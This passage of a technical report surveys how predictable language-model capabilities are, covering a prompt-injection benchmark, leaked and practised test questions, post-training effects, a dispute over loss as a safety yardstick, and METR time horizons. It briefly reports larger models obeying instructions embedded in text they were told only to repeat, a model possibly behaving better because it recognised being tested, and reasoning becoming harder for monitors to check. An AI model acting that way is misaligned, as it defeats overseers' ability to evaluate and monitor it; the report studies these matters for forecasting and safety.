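An improving trend can also reverse. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, models had to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying any instruction inside it. They improved up to about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore. A ladder that ended at 10^21 operations would have shown only the improvement. On NeQA, many model families answered roughly at random until about 10^22 operations, so a ladder that stopped there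 would not have shown the decline that followed.

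## Leaked test questions and practice on the test task

A test score can also rise with scale because larger models memorise more of the test. This can happen through contamination, when the training data includes the test questions or their answers. A model can also practise on the test task if its training data includes similar questions in the same format, but not the test's own. Either will probably give a model a higher score than an equally able model trained with neither.

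Suppose 10% of a test's questions have leaked, and every model in a series would get 40% of the test right without the leak. If a model recalls a leaked answer with probability r, and otherwise relies on its skill, its score is

score = a + f × r × (1 − a)

where a is the clean accuracy (40%) and f is the leaked share (10%). Larger models recall more:

| Recall of leaked answers | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
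|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 44.2% | 45.4% |

The score rises by nearly 5 points even though the models are equally skilled. The rise is perfectly regular, so a line can fit it well and still give a wrong forecast. A forecaster who extended the line by two steps would predict 47.8%, but even a model that recalled every leaked answer would score only 46%.

### Leaks at known doses

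Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured this effect by leaking questions on purpose. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, kept 10,000 out of the training text, and inserted each of the others at random points between 4 and 144 times. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

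| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy rises by 10 points from the smallest model to the largest on unseen questions and by 19 points on questions seen four times, so the leak roughly doubles the slope of the curve. Recall of the questions seen four times, calculated with the formula above, rises from about 10% to 32%. After 144 repetitions, even the smallest model answers nearly every question correctly, so the curve is flat.

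Further training on new text weakens the effect. A 124-million-parameter model had an 18-point advantage on questions it had seen 12 times when it trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but no detectable advantage at 300. In another run, the team inserted all the questions early, and by 140 tokens per parameter the model did no better even on questions it had seen 144 times. Part of the effect remained when the team repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text.

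The team also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a public 7-billion-parameter model. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training.

Later experiments support these results. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 140 tokens per parameter. It gained about 1 point on questions seen 4 times and 19 points on those seen 144 times. The effect grew with model size from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise them. A model that saw the questions only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. One that saw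 them only in the last quarter remembered more than a model that saw them throughout.

Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that a few leaked copies probably matter little in many recent models. That seems right for leaks early in training but less certain for late ones. Meta estimated that contamination might have raised Llama 3's score by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. Such estimates are weaker evidence than experiments that leak questions deliberately, because they compare questions that overlap with the training text against questions that don't, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

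### Leaks in tests with written answers

A model must remember much more to write out a solution than to answer a multiple-choice question, where a faint memory of the right option can be enough. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, inserted the 5,000 problems and solutions of the MATH test into the training text of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and amount of test material.

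With up to 10 copies of the test in their training text, models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Those copies made up about 20% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's, so an accidental leak would rarely have this effect on models this small. Scores fell to almost zero when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had not learned any mathematics.

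It took far fewer copies of the test to change the loss than to change the score. The loss law for clean models put E, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, at 3.59 on the test's solutions. Almost every model trained with one or more copies of the test had a lower loss than that. Taken literally, this means that one copy usually lowered the loss further than unlimited compute would, but the estimate of E comes from five very small models, and Lourie and colleagues found such estimates very poor. The result still matters for two-step prediction because forecasters measure task loss on the same text that leaked, so a leak too small to change the score can distort the loss forecast.

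### Rewritten tests

Outsiders can look for signs of leaked test questions in a finished model by writing new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the same style.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math-7B | 52.9% | 42.8% |
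| Yi-34B-Chat | 64.1% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.8% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct | 41.9% | 40.9% |

With about a thousand new questions, a gap of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance, but gaps of 7 and 10 points are too large for that. The new questions may also be slightly harder, though that would affect every model.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated newer frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a maths competition. The competition has only 30 questions, so a single model's score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. An inflation of a few points in one model would be very hard to detect.

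Comparing scores on a test and a rewritten version of it can also understate the effect of leaked questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded test questions were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, although its developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. Training on a realistic number of these also raised accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark. It would probably also raise accuracy on new questions that closely imitate the old ones, which would narrow the gap between the two tests.

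### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how much of the progress in newer models came from practice. They tested 56 models without instruction tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is training compute, and c is the point where scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The team chose that date because that was when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

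They then finetuned all the models on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests.

Two further experiments suggest that practice caused the lead. Among older models alone, finetuned models led untreated ones by about as much as newer models had led older ones. The lead also depended on the question format. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag in the usual cloze format, but a large one when the team listed the options by letter. On MMLU, which normally uses letters, the lead vanished in the cloze format. The newer models had mostly become better at answering by letter, since memorising MMLU's answers alone should have preserved some advantage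 in the cloze format and given them none on the lettered versions of other tests.

Some of the lead may still reflect better training. In one version of the analysis, the estimate of the remaining gap has a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K, so a real difference of several points in maths could have gone undetected. The adjustment also removed less of the lead on some harder tests, only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, though it removed nearly all of it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The practice questions may have been a poor match for MMLU Pro, since most had four options and MMLU Pro questions have ten. When the team cut MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

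Practice on 64,000 questions also lowered the training compute at which the older models' MMLU scores began to rise, from about 10^22 operations to about 6 × 10^20, roughly 17 times less. A straight line against the logarithm of compute accounted for 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after it. Switching to the Brier score still left the early part of the curve flat, as Du and colleagues also found.

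These models come from many developers, so the fit isn't a ladder forecast, but the Pythia models share one training recipe and show the same effect. Before practice, they all scored near chance on MMLU, so scale appeared to make no difference. After practice, they followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Practice also shrank the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute to about a sixth of its apparent size.

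### A smoother curve for a narrower skill

A forecaster could therefore make many breakthroughs easier to predict by giving every ladder model enough practice on the test task. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge, the resulting curve describes specialist models. It predicts how a large model will do after preparation for that test. The more a developer prepares a model for a test, the less we can infer from its score about tasks it wasn't prepared for.

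How much this matters depends on what the practice teaches. On MMLU, practice seems mainly to let models express knowledge they already have, so the score after practice may be the better measure of that knowledge. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a more worrying case, in which training on reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, raised MuSR scores by up to 22 points but did not improve scores on a control benchmark. The gains from training on MBPP, a set of Python problems, did carry over to HumanEval.

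Developers can also give a model practice for a benchmark during pretraining without copying any of its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favouring the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so a search for leaks would find little. But the benchmark is no longer an independent sample of what the model can do, because it was used to choose the training data.

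Equal practice is also hard to define. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) finetuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their alternative starts with reinforcement learning on one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without the answer key, and is rewarded when an answer matches the one it gives most often. A model trained on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, so the gain didn't come only from fitting the practised questions.

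Maths-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the original by an average of 27 points, but this lead nearly vanished with this method. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. So practice accounts for much of the difference between these models, but some training adds ability that remains after all the models have practised.

### How to detect leaks and practice

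A developer can search its own training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders usually can't see the training data. They can try to infer from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data, but *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work in which such methods barely beat chance on the Pythia models.

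Changing the test is more informative. If accuracy collapses when the tester rewords a question or alters its numbers, the model was probably reciting. Sampling answers more randomly can also expose recitation. When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, scores fell by a factor of about 2 in lightly contaminated models and up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones.

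*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes deliberately inserting some test questions into the training data at known doses to calibrate a correction. In the example at the start of this section, a developer who knew that 10% of the test had leaked, and measured 90% recall on the inserted questions, could calculate the clean score of 40% from the observed 45.4%. The developer still needs a good estimate of how much of the test leaked by accident.

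Practice on the test task also raises scores on new questions, so detecting it requires other checks. A tester can put the same questions in another format, or add a control benchmark from the same subject on which the model scores well above chance. If scores improve only on the target benchmark, the gain is probably narrow. The tester can also finetune all the models on the same practice questions. Models that barely improve were probably trained on the task already, unless they started close to the maximum score.

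### When small and large models had different exposure

Unequal exposure can ruin a forecast even if every score is accurate. The table shows how large the error is in results from Bordt and colleagues. The forecast for their 1.6-billion-parameter model comes from extending a straight line fitted to the scores of their three smaller models against the logarithm of model size.

| Ladder models | Forecast | Actual score, questions unseen | Actual score, questions seen 4 times |
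|---|---|---|---|
| Questions unseen | 51% | 52% | 68% |
| Questions seen 4 times | 71% | 52% | 68% |

When the small models and the large model had the same exposure to the test questions, the forecast missed by 1 to 3 points. If only the large model had seen the questions, it would beat the forecast by 16 points and appear to have improved unexpectedly. If only the small models had seen them, the forecast would be 19 points too high. This could happen by accident if the small models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the large one on several hundred, because the large model would have more time to forget the questions. If a tenth of the test had leaked instead of all of it, the forecast would be only about 2 points too low in the first case and about 1 point too high in the second.

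Unequal practice can distort the curve more than leaked questions do, because it affects every question. Suppose a developer trains the small models on ordinary web text and adds exam-style questions only to the large model's training data. If the small models were all trained with less than 10^22 operations, they would probably guess on lettered MMLU, and the large model's score would look like a breakthrough. Giving every model the same share of practice questions at the same stage of training avoids most of this problem. The developer also needs to drop leaked questions from every model's score before fitting the curve, because larger models remember more of them even when every model sees the same number of copies.

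## Abilities that depend on later training, tools and thinking time

Ladder models usually get only pretraining. Developers train the large model that people end up using further, first to follow instructions and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. They may also let it run programs, search the web and write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A forecast from pretrained models leaves out the effects of all this. Giving the small models the same training, tools and thinking time may not fix the forecast, because they often gain very little from them.

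Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted curves to GSM8K scores with and without written reasoning. Their curves give the following scores for models equivalent to Llama 2 models of rising training compute:

| Equivalent training compute | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.5% | 3% |
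| 10^23 | 7% | 19% |
| 10^24 | 18% | 64% |

Reasoning seems to add half a point at 10^22 operations, but it adds about 46 points at 10^24. A majority vote over five attempts adds less than 1 point at the smallest scale and about 11 at the largest.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar threshold. Suppose training rewards only correct answers and the model gets eight attempts at each problem. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will produce at least one correct answer 57% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% chance will do so less than 1% of the time, which leaves training almost nothing to reinforce. Easier problems and partial rewards help, but a small model can still learn nothing from a set of problems that would quickly improve a larger one. Tool use also has a threshold, since a model has to be able to write a working command before it can benefit from a terminal.

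### Forecasting from other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues used models other developers had already released, so they didn't have to train a ladder. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, and looked for a few underlying factors behind the scores. One factor, roughly a weighted average of the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97%.

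They then predicted the score on a new task from the three factors:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three factors, σ is a sigmoid, and the β's and α are constants fitted to the task. Within a model family, each factor rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but the slopes differ a great deal between families. Ten times more compute raised the first factor by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. Because of these differences, a single curve against compute works badly when the models come from different developers.

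To test the method, the team fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four BIG-bench tasks known for breakthroughs. For the two language tasks, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested it on the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the 47 models were almost perfect. The table gives the root mean squared error in points, on a scale adjusted for guessing.

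| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The team also published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted the newer models' performance well.

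Researchers used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would perform as agents, meaning models that act over many rounds, for example by issuing commands and reading the results. On a collection of tasks called AgentBench, the predicted scores were typically off by about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, a similar collection, the prediction for GPT-4 was off by about 6 points. Programming ability had a large weight in both prediction formulas.

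That is encouraging, but one test held out only two models and the other only one. The method also needs the target model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which don't exist until someone has trained it. A developer could first forecast the three factors from compute within its own model family, but any error in that step would carry into the final forecast. Ruan and colleagues say their laws apply mainly to questions about post-training and not directly to pretraining. They tested mostly simple prompting and simple agents, and left finetuning and heavier use of computation at answer time to future work. Their results show that agent scores closely followed general ability in 2023, but it is much less clear that they still do when developers train models specifically to act as agents.

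### Finetuning as an early probe

Snell and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave small models some later training, to bring a breakthrough into view early. In their method, a model's score stays at its floor until its pretraining loss falls below a threshold E. Finetuning on D examples of the task moves the threshold to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. Snell and colleagues fitted them to finetuned versions of one model saved at different stages of pretraining. The most useful results came from the smallest sets of examples that still lifted some models above chance, often a few hundred. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the forecast.

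The method's best forecasts were made with a quarter of the compute needed, so they would give about a year's notice if a developer's largest model used four times as much compute each year. The method also gives a range of uncertainty, which for MMLU and GSM8K was concentrated near the true threshold but had a fairly long tail.

A forecaster can use this method only if finetuning lifts at least some of the available models above chance. It also requires solved examples, which are easy to find for school maths and much harder to find for a week-long research project. The predicted threshold applies to a pretrained model with a few examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning or tools could give a weaker model the ability, and then the warning would come too late.

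### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer who knows how much compute a pretraining run will use might ask how good the model could become after the best available post-training. In their work on prescriptive scaling, Zhang and colleagues estimated this from thousands of post-trained models. At each level of pretraining compute, they looked for the score that 98% of the models stay below, and fitted

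boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log C)

Here y₀ is the floor, L is how far the curve rises above it, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. The boundary uses the 98% mark because the single best score is often an outlier. For a model pretrained with 10^24 operations, the boundary was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU Pro, 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA.

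To test whether the boundary lasts, the team divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next. On BIG-bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, though an error of 2 points can mean that twice as many models scored above it as intended. On the hardest MATH problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models scored above the boundary, and the maths boundary kept rising.

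The same two tests, MATH and IFEval, had the largest gap between pretrained and post-trained models. Pretrained models scored far below the boundary on both, but were already close to it on MMLU Pro. A forecast from pretraining therefore seems safest on tests of knowledge, where later training adds little. Scores on maths and instruction following depend heavily on methods that developers keep improving.

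The checks covered only compute levels found in both periods, so they test whether the boundary is stable over time, not whether it extrapolates to larger models. Taking compute into account also reduced the error less than one might expect. Averaged over the six tests, the error in the share of models below the boundary was 2.2 percentage points with the fitted curve and 3.6 with a flat line that ignored compute.

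### Curves for reinforcement learning

If later training had a regular curve of its own, a forecaster could add it to the pretraining forecast. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that within single training runs, the pass rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning continued. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and successfully predicted the pass rate up to 100,000.

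The pass rate levelled off higher with some training recipes than with others, so a developer has to refit the curve after changing the recipe. The held-out problems were also of the same kind as the training problems. This sort of forecast extends a run that has already started on an existing model. It doesn't predict how much a model a hundred times larger would gain from the same training, which a forecast from small models would have to do.

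### Equal loss and equal ability

Two-step prediction relies on the tendency of models trained on the same data to have equal ability at equal loss. Lourie and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that this tendency holds across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even the way the model divides text into tokens. Snell's team also found that, at equal pretraining loss, models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters had similar scores, and that finetuning shifted their thresholds by the same amount.

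This regularity is useful to a developer who keeps the data fixed, since a change that lowers the loss should then improve the model's abilities, even if nobody can say in advance which ones. But the regularity doesn't follow from the definition of loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because extra confidence in right answers can offset extra mistakes. On a test with two options per question, a model that gives the right option a probability of 51% every time answers every question correctly, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right option 99% on four-fifths of the questions and 10% on the rest has an average loss of only 0.47, but gets a fifth of the questions wrong.

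Changing the training data breaks the match in practice, as it did when models trained on C4 and RedPajama were compared on several texts. Later training can break it completely.

### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

This technical question became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed adopting perplexity as a common measure to inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit.

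Pachocki's case has strengths. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists his main reasons. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has tested yet. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is itself risky.

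But such a warning doesn't identify the ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. The first claim describes results that had already appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as objecting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

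Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows some figures from his charts, as 机器之心 reports them. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
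| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so the losses are comparable only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points, almost half of its rise from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss hardly changed. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that a given loss implies a rough minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum.

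Loss and the index score also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best index score nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Yet Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of the same size in the index when the loss began to fall much faster in 2026. These are all trends across successive frontier models, so they aren't evidence against ladder forecasts. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

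Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in open models is not explained by lower pretraining loss. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's index score from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss. The result changed little when loss was measured on code, web text or other material.

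If that also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, and a limit would itself lead developers to move effort from pretraining to whatever the limit did not restrict.

Kaplan also argues that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and report a higher loss without harming the finished model. This would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

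The most contested part of the reply concerns safety. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In support, Anthropic published misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four models that went through post-training together. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test.

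OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. This worries OpenAI because it leaves less for a human or another program to check. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would reflect gains that loss does not measure. But a developer can measure it only after reinforcement learning, when the model already has the abilities the limit was supposed to hold back.

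## Long-horizon planning

Tasks that would take a skilled person a day have many steps, and small models usually fail at them outright. These tasks require both planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) and execution (carrying them out), and performance on them depends on reinforcement learning and tools. Almost all the evidence on whether this performance is predictable comes from a trend across successive frontier models. The few experiments that vary model size mostly test execution.

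### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring AI ability in units of human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. Professionals do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
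2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with h = 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours if β = 1 and about 70 minutes if β = 0.6.

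METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. The people METR times are new to each task, so an employee who knows the project may finish a 2-hour task faster. A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

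### The trend across releases

The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated it again. The last column is derived from the doubling times.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
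|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

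This trend is fitted to successive frontier models, not forecast from small ones, so it can change when developers change their methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several ways of fitting METR's time horizons and three other measures. On three of the four, including METR's, the best fit was one line for models without reasoning and another for reasoning models. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so extrapolating the first would have underestimated the reasoning models.

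The fourth measure, from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time, even over one year. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 90 hours after a year if it doubles every seven months and about 270 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR hasn't fitted a curve that levels off, both because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The trend therefore can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

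### Does a model fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the p^k rule with each minute counted as a step. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that completes half of 1-hour tasks completes a quarter of 2-hour tasks.

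The formula predicts the horizon at any level of reliability from the 50% horizon alone. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times as long (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon about 1/69 as long. The table compares the 80% prediction with METR's measurements. The o3 and GPT-5 figures are METR's, as reported by tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated from numbers in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

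| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

Ord had only the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched his prediction within the margin of error. Later models are further from the prediction, partly because of how METR fits its curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. METR recalculated the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio of the 80%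 horizon to the 50% horizon was then more than 0.2, still below the predicted 0.32.

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve:

p(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The value of k was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for the people METR timed.

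With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 37 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes under a constant failure rate. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon can differ 20-fold. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

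A falling failure rate can mean that models recover from mistakes, but it also appears if some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose a model has a half-life of 8 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It completes 58% of 1-hour tasks. Squaring that predicts 34% for 2-hour tasks, but the model completes 45%, because most of the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. GPT-5's mixture of tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved fits this explanation.

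As models improved, k changed little, and almost all the progress came from λ, which stretches the whole curve. The 2025 paper likewise found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. A forecaster can therefore extend either trend with about equal confidence, but the 80% horizon reaches a given length later. With k = 0.6, the delay is about 2.7 doublings, or 10 months at the November 2026 pace.

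### What changes with model size

The closest thing to a small-model curve for long tasks comes from Sinha and colleagues, who gave models of different sizes a running-total task. This task tests only execution. Booking a flight also requires planning, because a person has to decide to compare times, then baggage rules, then reviews, as well as look up each fact and combine it with the others.

Across Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, the gains in the number of turns showed no sign of shrinking as the models got larger. Combining several parallel answers from one model didn't reproduce the gain from using a larger model.

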